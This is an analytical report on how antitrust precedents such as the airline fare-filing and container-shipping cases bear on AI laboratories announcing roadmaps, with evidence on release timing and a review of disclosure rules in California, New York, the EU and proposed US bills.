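Competition law in the United States and Europe generally lets a firm watch its rivals and respond, even if their prices or plans end up alike. It forbids rivals to coordinate by agreement, and an agreement can consist of public announcements, without a meeting or a signature.

Eight American airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a jointly used service that passed them on to travel agents and to the other airlines. A fare could carry a "first ticket date", the future day on which it would supposedly go on sale. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), an airline that wanted higher fares would file them with a first ticket date a few weeks away. Others could file the same increase for the same date or propose a different one. If some held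 out, the airlines postponed the date and kept negotiating. When all of them had filed the same increase, fares rose together.

An airline could also use the fares it filed to threaten a competitor. In April 1989, Delta offered a discount on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, where American wanted to limit discounts to a few flights. American responded by filing the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same code and last day of sale as its Dallas–Chicago fares. Delta understood the threat and restricted its discount, and American then withdrew the Atlanta fares. As a result, some travelers paid up to $138 more for a round trip.

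The Department of Justice identified more than 50 such agreements. Its economic expert estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. In the Los Angeles Times (1994), the head of the department's antitrust division compared the exchanges to conspirators' conversations over the telephone or in hotel rooms. The airlines settled without a trial or admitting anything.

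The settlement banned first ticket dates and most other advance information about fares for ten years. Airlines could still talk in public about fare changes they were considering, as long as they gave no effective dates and no amounts for particular routes. They could also use any public information when setting their own fares, and lobby the government together.

According to the European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016), container carriers on routes from East Asia to Europe announced price increases in rounds, between 7 and 12 times a year from 2009 to 2015. In one round, all 14 carriers announced increases of $500 to $550 per standard container, effective November 1, 2012. The first carrier announced its increase on September 26 and the last on October 25. No carrier ever announced a decrease, although prices were often falling.

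The European Commission accepted that a genuinely public announcement by one firm is generally lawful, but was concerned that this changes when competitors respond with their own. The carriers' announcements were of very little use to customers because they gave the size of a price increase without the full price, and the carrier could cancel the increase. A carrier could therefore propose an increase, see whether the others joined in, and withdraw it without losing business if they didn't.

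The carriers denied wrongdoing, and the case ended without a finding that they had broken the law. They promised to stop announcing only the size of a price increase. Any prices they published would list the main components, which make up about 90% of the total, and would appear no more than 31 days before taking effect, when many customers book. These prices would be binding as maximums.

In both cases, regulators objected to information that was precise enough for rivals to coordinate around and easy to withdraw before a customer could rely on it. That helps explain why the remedies seem to contradict each other. The airlines could keep making vague statements but had to drop dates, while the shipping carriers had to drop vague statements but could publish detailed, dated prices. A vague remark about fares was too imprecise for airlines to negotiate with. A full shipping price that the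 carrier had to honor helped customers choose between carriers, and any carrier that announced a high one risked losing customers to a cheaper competitor.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the reasoning and the law remains uncertain. *Monckton Chambers' Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* describes the shipping case as a significant departure from the *Woodpulp* case law, which required evidence of collusion beyond the publication of prices. The firm was not a neutral observer, since one of its barristers had represented a carrier.

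### An offer to slow down if others do

European law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit technical development, as well as from fixing prices. In 2021, EU regulators fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An agreement between AI laboratories to delay better models would also limit technical development, although its purpose would be very different.

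The table applies the airline and shipping cases to four things Ash could announce. No court has ruled on an AI slowdown, so the risks are inferred from these cases.

| What Ash announces | Likely legal risk | What Birch can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Its next model needs two more months of security work | Low: Ash decides alone, and customers learn when to expect the model | Wait as well, or take Ash's customers |
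| The whole industry should go more slowly | Fairly low: it includes no dates or amounts | Agree in public and change nothing |
| It will pause training for six months from March 1 if Birch does the same | High: it is a precise proposal to a competitor | Accept, refuse or suggest another date |
| The government should require every laboratory to pause | Low in the United States, where the law protects lobbying | Support or oppose the law |

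The conditional offer would do most to solve Ash's strategic problem, but it also most resembles an airline's first ticket date. Customers learn only that they may get a model later, depending on what Birch says. If Birch replies with the same date, the two announcements look like an offer and an acceptance.

In the United States, the offer might cause legal trouble even if Birch ignored it. Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a 2004 conference call that it would stop undercutting its only rival if that company left Valassis's customers alone. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that this was an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Investors had a legitimate interest in the company's plans, but the commission thought they didn't need that much detail about how Valassis would respond to its competitor.

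Making Ash's offer binding, as the carriers did with their prices, would probably not help. The carriers protected their customers by committing never to charge more than they had announced, whereas Ash would be committing to give customers less. A closer match to the shipping remedy would be a promise never to release a model without a specified set of safety tests. Customers could rely on that promise, and Ash could still do more tests or finish testing sooner.

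American courts have not been receptive to the idea that competition itself is too dangerous, which Ash might invoke by arguing that the pause prevents a catastrophe. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that weighing such dangers against competition was a matter for Congress. European law exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided they also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. Joint research on safety tests could meet those conditions fairly easily. A pause by every leading laboratory would have difficulty meeting the requirement to leave substantial competition in place, however well the pause worked.

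Ash could more safely stop for its own reasons, let outsiders confirm it, and attach no conditions. Birch could then lawfully take the news into account. The airline settlement let each carrier consider public information when setting its own fares, and European law lets firms adapt to what they see competitors doing. But Ash would have to stop first, and it alone would bear the disadvantage if Birch carried on. Without a waiver or a law, competition rules push laboratories towards the kind of slowdown that requires the most trust in a rival.

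## What AI companies have announced and how rivals have acted

OpenAI has published more dated plans than other leading AI developers. Its record of keeping to those plans shows how much rivals could have relied on them, and rivals' release dates show what they did at the time.

### OpenAI's plan for GPT-5

On February 12, 2025, Altman posted a plan for OpenAI's next models, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced the same day. OpenAI would release GPT-4.5 first, then GPT-5, a system combining much of the company's technology. It would no longer release o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, as a separate product. Asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would arrive, Altman replied "weeks / months".

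This plan replaced an earlier one. Only a few weeks before, OpenAI's product chief had said that o3 was on track for February or March, according to Waters (2025), in *OpenAI to Consolidate AI Models with GPT-5 Launch*. The new plan lasted seven weeks. On April 4, Altman announced a "change of plans" in a post also reproduced by Willison (2025). OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, after all, and GPT-5 would follow in a few months. Altman's reasons, quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans*, were that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it first thought, that combining everything was harder than expected, and that the company needed enough computing capacity to meet demand.

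The outcomes were mixed. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025 (Kahn, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, 2025), and introduced GPT-5 on August 7 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 and the new era of work*, 2025).

| Announced in 2025 | What OpenAI said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | o3 will come out in February or March | It came out on April 16 |
| February 12 | GPT-4.5 will come out in "weeks" | It took 15 days |
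| February 12 | GPT-4.5 will be the last model without step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4.1, released on April 14, also lacked it |
| February 12 | o3 will not come out separately | OpenAI reversed this on April 4 |
| February 12 | GPT-5 will come out in "months" | It took almost six months |
| April 4 | o3 and o4-mini will come out in about two weeks | They took 12 days |
| April 4 | GPT-5 will come out in a few months | It took four months |

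After February 12, OpenAI kept to its dates better than to its list of products. But the dates it kept were either too close for a rival to build anything in response or too vague to plan around. The detail most useful to a competitor, that o3 would not be released on its own, turned out to be wrong. A laboratory that had slowed its work because of it would have faced a strong new reasoning model nine weeks after the announcement.

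xAI released Grok 3 five days after Altman's February post, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet twelve days after it. Neither company could have trained its model in that time, and Musk had said in early January that Grok 3's pretraining was complete. The post could have changed their launch dates by a few days at most.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI announced two targets for automating its own research, presented by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*). By September 2026, the company wanted a system with the abilities of a research intern, which would significantly speed up human researchers. By March 2028, it wanted a fully autonomous researcher, meaning a system able to handle entire research projects (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully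 Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Altman said that OpenAI might "totally fail" but that the public should know its goals.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first target. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. But in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

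OpenAI met its target by this definition, since interns also need supervision. The day before the announcement, the company's agents had found their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which is well beyond the work expected of an intern.

It is less clear how much the agents sped up the research itself, which was part of the original description. OpenAI reported that many of its staff thought the speed-up was meaningful, but warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the activity it had measured. OpenAI also chose the definition and did the measuring, so Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that it reached the goal "according to its own metrics".

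OpenAI has changed the wording of its second target but not the date. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own researchers. OpenAI could reach that point without a fully autonomous researcher. In September, the company again said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but described one that would work under human supervision. A competitor could have taken the June wording as a sign of delay, or as a gentler description for readers who worry about automation.

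There is no public sign that these targets led a rival to change its plans. The targets may not have seemed especially ambitious. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the US government that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. A company that believed this would have had little reason to speed up because a competitor hoped to automate research by 2028.

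### What Anthropic and Google publish in advance

Anthropic and Google usually announce a model on the day they release it, and give only vague notice beforehand. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, it promised "substantially larger improvements" in the coming weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed almost eight weeks later. In October 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3 would come out that year, and Google released it on November 18. Rivals learned little from either statement, because they already expected both companies to release major models every few months.

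Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published a roadmap for its safety work, but the roadmap covers protective measures and gives no dates for new models.

The firmest dates developers publish are for withdrawing old models. Customers need these dates so they can move their software to another model before the old one stops working. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied 141 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. The developers typically announced a version's retirement 11 months after its release and withdrew it at 16 months. By the time of the announcement, the version's share of revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace had fallen to 2.5% of its peak. Developers can safely commit to withdrawal dates because the dates reveal almost nothing a competitor could use.

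### How quickly one release follows another

Zhang and colleagues also measured the timing of new releases on OpenRouter. They counted a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability among the versions available when it came out. Thirty frontier versions appeared between February 2024 and May 2026. Eight were from Anthropic, which earned the most revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's.

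That gap is shorter than chance would suggest. If the other 22 versions had appeared at random over the 116 weeks, the median gap would have been about three and a half weeks, and a median of one week or less would have occurred less than one time in ten. But eight releases is a very small sample, and developers may have had common reasons to launch at similar times, such as a new generation of chips. Anthropic also couldn't have built a model in a week, so it could only have chosen when to release one that was nearly ready.

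Developers have a strong reason to keep releasing models whether or not rivals announce anything. The median frontier version on OpenRouter loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and three quarters within twenty weeks. Newer versions from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. A developer that hears in February about a competing model planned for July should therefore expect its current model to lose most of its share by July anyway. These figures come from customers who can switch easily, so sales under long contracts probably decline more slowly.

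Zhang and colleagues use these estimates to model a release race between two equal developers. The best achievable capability rises steadily, and each month each firm either pays to release a version at that level or keeps selling its old one. The estimates imply that three equally capable developers competing on the marketplace would each have 27% of the market. A developer about three and a half months of progress ahead of the other two would have 46%, and one the same amount behind would have 14%. Since a firm gains more from leading than it loses from trailing, the two firms in the model take turns in the lead.

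| Cost of a release (share of the market's annual revenue) | Releases per firm each year | Median months from a rival's release to a firm's own | Releases per firm if the two maximized their joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 1.1 |

In the calculation, if a release costs between 1% and 3% of annual revenue, each firm's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's and no stable pattern emerges.

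In this model of two firms, neither announces anything, and each knows only how far both firms' current products have fallen behind the frontier. Yet when releases are cheap, each firm follows the other's release with its own within a month or two. So when a real developer quickly follows a rival's release, that is poor evidence that a roadmap prompted it.

The last column of the table also suggests that tacit collusion over release dates could modestly slow releases. At a cost of 0.6%, two firms that coordinated perfectly would each release three models a year instead of four. Only releases would slow, because the model assumes that firms cannot change how fast the frontier advances.

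Zhang and colleagues find that customers and firms together would benefit from more frequent releases than the race produces. But their calculation counts only profits and the value of the models to customers, not accidents or misuse, so it can't show that a faster race would be better for everyone.

### Launches in the same week

Several Chinese developers release models around Lunar New Year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) traces this pattern to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model nine days before the holiday. The model alarmed investors and erased $589 billion in market value. In 2026 the holiday fell on February 17, and Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba released major models between February 11 and 16.

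These companies could have chosen the same week without seeing each other's roadmaps, because the date of the holiday is known years ahead and many people have time to try a new app during it. American film studios release films on holiday weekends for much the same reason. Competition may have added to the rush, because the press had reported that DeepSeek would release its next model, V4, in mid-February. V4 did not appear that month, so any company that hurried to release first was acting on a false report.

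American developers sometimes launch on the same day. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic moved its release 15 minutes earlier. This was preemption, but 15 minutes can't have affected how carefully either company tested its model.

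Anthropic's release of a new version of Claude in August 2025 is harder to interpret. AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025) said the release came earlier in the same week as GPT-5 and "in anticipation" of it. Anthropic could have known roughly when GPT-5 was coming, because The Verge had reported in late July that OpenAI planned to release it in early August. But "in anticipation" is the reporter's interpretation of the timing, and Anthropic may have planned to release that week anyway.

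Launches are also more likely to coincide by chance now that developers release so many models. OpenAI lists release dates of September 3, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, September 22 for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 29 for GPT-6.1 Sol and October 26 for GPT-6.1 Terra. A competitor that chose a September launch date without knowing OpenAI's plans would have had a good chance of launching within a week of one of these releases.

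### Responses to releases and rumors

OpenAI's best-known response to a competitor followed Google's release of Gemini 3. Thirteen days after the release, on December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. To improve ChatGPT, OpenAI would postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December. If so, OpenAI released it at most about three weeks early. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped by directing more resources to ChatGPT but had not determined the release date. In this report's terms, OpenAI may have raced by releasing earlier, but the public record doesn't show whether it spent more or dropped any tests.

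OpenAI did not declare a code red when Pichai promised Gemini 3 in October. A leaked memo indicates that Altman warned staff before the code red that Google's progress could cause the company temporary difficulties, but OpenAI apparently reorganized only after the model was out. By then, it could test Gemini 3 itself, and customers could switch to it. Google similarly declared its own code red in December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

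OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 showed that a rumor can be enough to make a rival act when acting on it is cheap. Researchers at OpenAI had heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents took around 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof on September 5. Axios reported that this cost millions of dollars.

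The rumor was exaggerated. After finishing its proof, OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned that they had instead solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI had hurried to match a result that they did not have. The rumor had suggested that AI could now solve such problems, and Altman explained that OpenAI was "curious if ours could do it too".

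Even here, the rumor was only part of the reason. OpenAI had begun training the new model on August 28, and it says a recent large jump in the model's performance also inspired the effort. Without the rumor, OpenAI might have tried the same problems a few weeks later.

### Leaks and prediction markets

Rivals can learn much of what a roadmap would tell them from other sources. Reporters published GPT-5's approximate release date two weeks in advance, and a leaked draft about Claude Mythos revealed Anthropic's progress before the company announced it. Developers also test unreleased models in public under invented names. In early April 2025, OpenAI put an early version of GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as "Quasar Alpha", so any competitor could try it more than a week before its release.

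Prediction markets combine such clues into a single number. On sites such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if, for example, a company releases a certain model by a certain date. A price of 70 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 70%. Some traders may have inside knowledge, and their trades can move the price in a way that reveals a date the company has kept secret. In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

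A roadmap is therefore likely to add least to what outsiders know in the last few weeks before a launch, when reporters, testers and traders all have good information. It could add more about plans that are years away. In October 2025, few people outside OpenAI could have guessed that the company's target date for an automated researcher was March 2028.

### What would show that a roadmap changed a rival's plans

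Researchers would first need to know what the rival had intended to do. Ding argues that before classifying a competitor's response to a warning as acceleration, researchers should compare the date of the response with computing or launch schedules set before the warning, and the same applies to roadmaps. They would also need to measure what the rival already expected.

Suppose that on March 1 Birch gives an auditor its schedule, which lists a new model for November 10. On March 15, Ash announces that it will release its own model in September, and the chance of that happening, as implied by the price on a prediction market, rises from 30% to 75%. Birch then releases its model on September 20, 51 days ahead of schedule. If Birch's models normally come out 15 days late, this one came out 66 days earlier than expected.

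Birch might still have finished early for its own reasons, so one case would prove little. It would be stronger evidence if, across many announcements, rivals moved their dates a lot after big surprises and hardly at all after news the market had expected.

The number of announcements needed to detect a shift in release dates depends on how unpredictable those dates are. If releases usually miss their schedules by about 40 days in either direction, researchers would need about 14 surprising announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 30 days, and about 125 to have the same chance of detecting a shift of 10 days. OpenAI's plan for GPT-5, the revision in April and the two research targets provide only a handful, and some were too vague to count.

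Even a long list of announcements would be hard to study because so much happens at once. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with releases. A version's revenue share was about 23% lower on average in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model than in the four weeks before. The share fell by about 21% in periods with no comparable release nearby. They found only 310 such periods, compared with more than 9,000 cases in which a version faced a new rival, so they could not isolate the effect of a release simply by comparing the two. Announcements and leaks overlap with releases and with each other, so their effects are even harder to separate.

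Market prices are also an imperfect measure of what rivals expect, because a rival may know more than traders do. Google, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it can probably predict some of Anthropic's plans better than traders can.

AI companies keep the kind of records a good test would require. OpenAI published figures on the computing power it used for reinforcement learning, a type of training based on trial and error, before and after it restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decrease. Anyone who looked only at Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, although total training barely changed. Similar figures from before and after a competitor's announcement would show whether a laboratory had sped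 up or had only moved computing power between projects.

Outsiders have no such figures for a response to a roadmap. The closest substitute is the reported schedule for GPT-5.2, which concerns a response to a release. The public record therefore contains no case in which a roadmap clearly made a rival spend more, release earlier, cut safety work or slow down. Roadmaps could still have shifted rivals' dates by several weeks in either direction, because a laboratory can change an unpublished date without outsiders noticing.

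## Disclosure rules for developers: what, to whom and when

A government could order AI developers to hand over their internal schedules, but lawmakers have so far mostly asked for other information. Transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union cover models ready for release, serious accidents, and developers' safety procedures. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public when its next model will come out.

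### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, with extra rules for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it gives outsiders access. The report must state the release date, but the developer can publish it that same day, so the report need not give rivals advance notice. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

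Developers don't have to publish a report on a model that only their own staff use. Large developers must instead send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Developers can also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

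New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's rules, but developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and large developers must file a statement of who owns them. Like California's law, it doesn't require developers to disclose information about future models.

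These laws could still make some promises to rivals more believable. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and not make materially false statements about its compliance. If Ash wrote into its framework that it would wait 14 days before using a new model in its research, breaking that promise would be illegal. But Ash could remove the promise and take up to 30 days to publish the change, so Birch might not find out until Ash had already skipped a full 14-day wait. The penalties are also light. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

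### Europe's early notice

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a roadmap. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, from the Act's explanatory notes, explains that developers plan training and set aside computing power well ahead.

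If Ash trained on 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, it would cross the European threshold in just under three days. Ash would know this when it booked the chips, so its notice could be due before training began.

A rival would learn little from that notice even if it leaked, because every frontier model crosses the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice for such models warned that there may be hundreds of such models within a few years. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it can protect trade secrets when doing so. Birch might learn of a training run months before the release if the Commission listed Ash's model when the notice arrived, but would learn almost nothing if the Commission waited until the release.

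The code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, asks for much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. A company that signs this chapter sorts its models into tiers of risk. For each kind of risk that has tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. It must also describe in general terms how it intends to develop a model over the next six months, and how later models may differ. The evaluation group METR (2025) has published a template for these documents, which includes a section for the estimated timelines.

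The estimates and the six-month descriptions together resemble a private roadmap. Companies send them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models. The code states that companies' plans may change. Companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The AI Office can't prove an estimate wrong just because one model arrives early, but it can check a company's estimates over time. Suppose Ash gave each of ten developments a 20% chance of happening by a certain date, and five happened. If the estimates were sound and the developments independent, five or more would happen only about 3% of the time. The office would have good reason to ask whether Ash was understating its speed. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026.

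### The bills before Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committees in the US House of Representatives but none had reached the floor. One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027.

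| Proposal | Main difference from the others | What it might reveal to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Depends on how much the regulator publishes |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | That a model is finished, if applications are public |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Little, unless evaluators leak |

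Restrepo wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (July 2026) that the act could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The MONITOR Act would probably matter more to the timing of a race, because Ash would have to submit a finished model for approval before selling it. Birch wouldn't have to find out about the submission. For example, the US drug regulator generally won't confirm that it has received an application for a new drug before it approves the drug, unless the company has already disclosed the application.

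The SAFE AI draft would also let people sue a developer over a model's unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so a developer that expected limits on capabilities would have a reason to finish its largest training runs first. It might cut the same tests to beat the government's timetable as it would to beat a rival's.

### A compulsory wait before AI improves AI

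In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer with a much stronger model could use it to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. In their forecasting exercise, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

The rule would bind Ash and Birch equally. Suppose Ash finishes a model on January 1 and Birch finishes a similar one on January 31. With a 60-day wait, Ash can use its model for research from March 2 and Birch from April 1. Ash is still a month ahead, so neither has fallen behind by waiting, but each still gains by finishing first. The same is true of the compulsory delay that Qi studied.

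A regulator would have to decide whether to publish the start of each wait. If it did, Birch would learn in January that Ash had a much stronger model, two months before the model could speed up Ash's research. Birch is only a month behind and might drop tests to catch up. If the regulator withheld the date until the wait ended, Birch would get much less warning.

The rule would also need to define "much stronger" carefully. If it compared each model only with the one before it, Ash could split a large advance into several small ones and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that triggered a wait.

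Some critics don't think the leading company should have so much influence over the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first call for a slowdown by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and asking whether the industry should regulate itself. If every developer waited the same length of time, Anthropic would keep any lead it had. A law with independent enforcement would address part of Karpf's objection, since a company can drop a voluntary wait at any time.

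### How different designs affect a rival

A rule requiring developers to disclose their actual roadmaps could take many forms. The table compares their likely effects if Ash must disclose its plans and Birch is deciding whether to move early.

| What Ash discloses | Who learns what | When someone can check it | What Birch gains by moving early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public release date | Everyone learns when Ash plans to release | When the date arrives | The most, because it knows which date to beat |
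| A public range of dates | Everyone learns the likely period | When the period ends | Less, because it may still come second |
| A capability threshold without a date | Everyone learns what Ash will do once a model has a certain ability | When outsiders test such a model | Little, unless Ash's threshold makes it stop |
| Confidential notice to a regulator | The regulator learns Ash's plans | Before release, if inspectors have access | Nothing, unless the notice leaks |
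| Plans published after a delay | Everyone learns what Ash had intended | At publication, by comparing plans with events | Little, because the release has passed |
| A total for the whole industry | Everyone learns the developers' combined plans | Only if someone audits each company's figures | Little if there are many developers, more if there are few |

Announcing a range reveals less than announcing a date, but it doesn't necessarily calm a race. In the earlier example, Ash had a fixed release date that was equally likely to be any month from 6 to 12. Suppose Ash truthfully announces either "months 6 to 8" or "months 9 to 12". Birch does best by releasing in month 6 after the first announcement and in month 9 after the second.

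| What Birch knows | Birch's average release month | Ash's average earnings ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 32.4 |
| The range | 7.7 | 27.4 |
| The exact date | 8.0 | 24.0 |

So Ash has good reason to prefer a range to a date, while Birch releases slightly earlier on average. The difference, a third of a month, depends on the numbers in the example. A regulator that wants to slow releases cannot assume that vaguer announcements will help.

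Publishing a capability threshold doesn't give rivals a date to beat. Ash might publish a rule that it won't release a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus until outside testers have failed to break the model's safeguards. Birch could copy that standard without learning how close Ash is to releasing such a model. But if reaching the threshold commits Ash to stop training altogether, Birch might keep training in the hope of overtaking it, so Ash's rule would need to depend on what Birch did.

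#### Confidential notice

A regulator with access to Ash's computers could check a plan before the release. In Ding's model, a confidential channel also let laboratories report more dangers without provoking their rivals. Reports become harder to keep confidential as more people read them. If ten agencies each had an independent 3% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 26%.

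In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that government AI safety institutes should readily share testing standards with their foreign counterparts but generally keep the results of tests on unreleased models to themselves. Leaked results could point a competitor to a line of research it hadn't thought promising. Forecasts of future capabilities fall in between, so institutes should decide case by case whether to share them. A company that stopped trusting an institute to keep its secrets might share only what the law required. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving other governments its conclusion about a danger without the date or the test scores.

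#### Delayed publication

How long a plan should stay secret depends on how long a rival could use it. Frontier model versions on OpenRouter lost most of their revenue share within months, so a planned release date would have little commercial value six months after release. A research method could stay useful for much longer. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

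If a developer delays publishing safety research, a competitor may release a less safe model than it would have with that research, or spend months repeating the work. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that laboratories may have commercial reasons for secrecy, such as being the first to comply when the rules become stricter. But it adds that ordinary causes, including the time it takes to write a paper, may explain most unpublished safety work.

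Internal schedules would be better published after a delay. Developers could be required to file their release plans with a regulator every quarter, and the regulator could publish them a year later. Rivals could not use the plans to rush, but everyone could see whether a company's public dates had matched its private ones. Researchers could also see whether Birch had moved its dates after Ash's announcements, which is evidence they lack today. Developers might keep their real plans out of the filings, so inspectors would need to compare the filings with bookings of computing power.

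#### Industry totals

Totals hide individual plans only when enough companies contribute. Suppose a regulator reports that three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, plan to use a total of 9 gigawatts for training next year. Birch plans to use 3, so it knows that Ash and Cedar together plan to use 6. If satellite images suggest that Cedar can use only 1, Birch can estimate that Ash plans to use 5.

Under guidance withdrawn in 2023, American antitrust agencies generally accepted surveys of health care prices and wages if at least five firms contributed, no firm accounted for more than a quarter of any figure, and the data were more than three months old. By that standard, there are few developers at the frontier to survey. The European code allows companies to draw on joint forecasts and surveys when they estimate their timelines. An industry-wide forecast would give governments time to prepare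 without identifying the company likely to lead, though it could still persuade every developer that the goal was close.

### Roadmaps for safety work

Developers can also publish plans for their protective measures while keeping their plans for models private. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The policy calls for a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as binding, but it promises to grade its progress in public. The policy also calls for regular risk reports, which the company can publish with sensitive passages removed. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready.

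Rivals gain less from beating a safety goal than from beating a product launch, and the public would benefit if they tried to beat a safety goal. If Ash announces that it will make its model weights much harder to steal by October, Birch might promise its customers the same by September. The main drawback would be that Birch diverts staff and computing power from other work.

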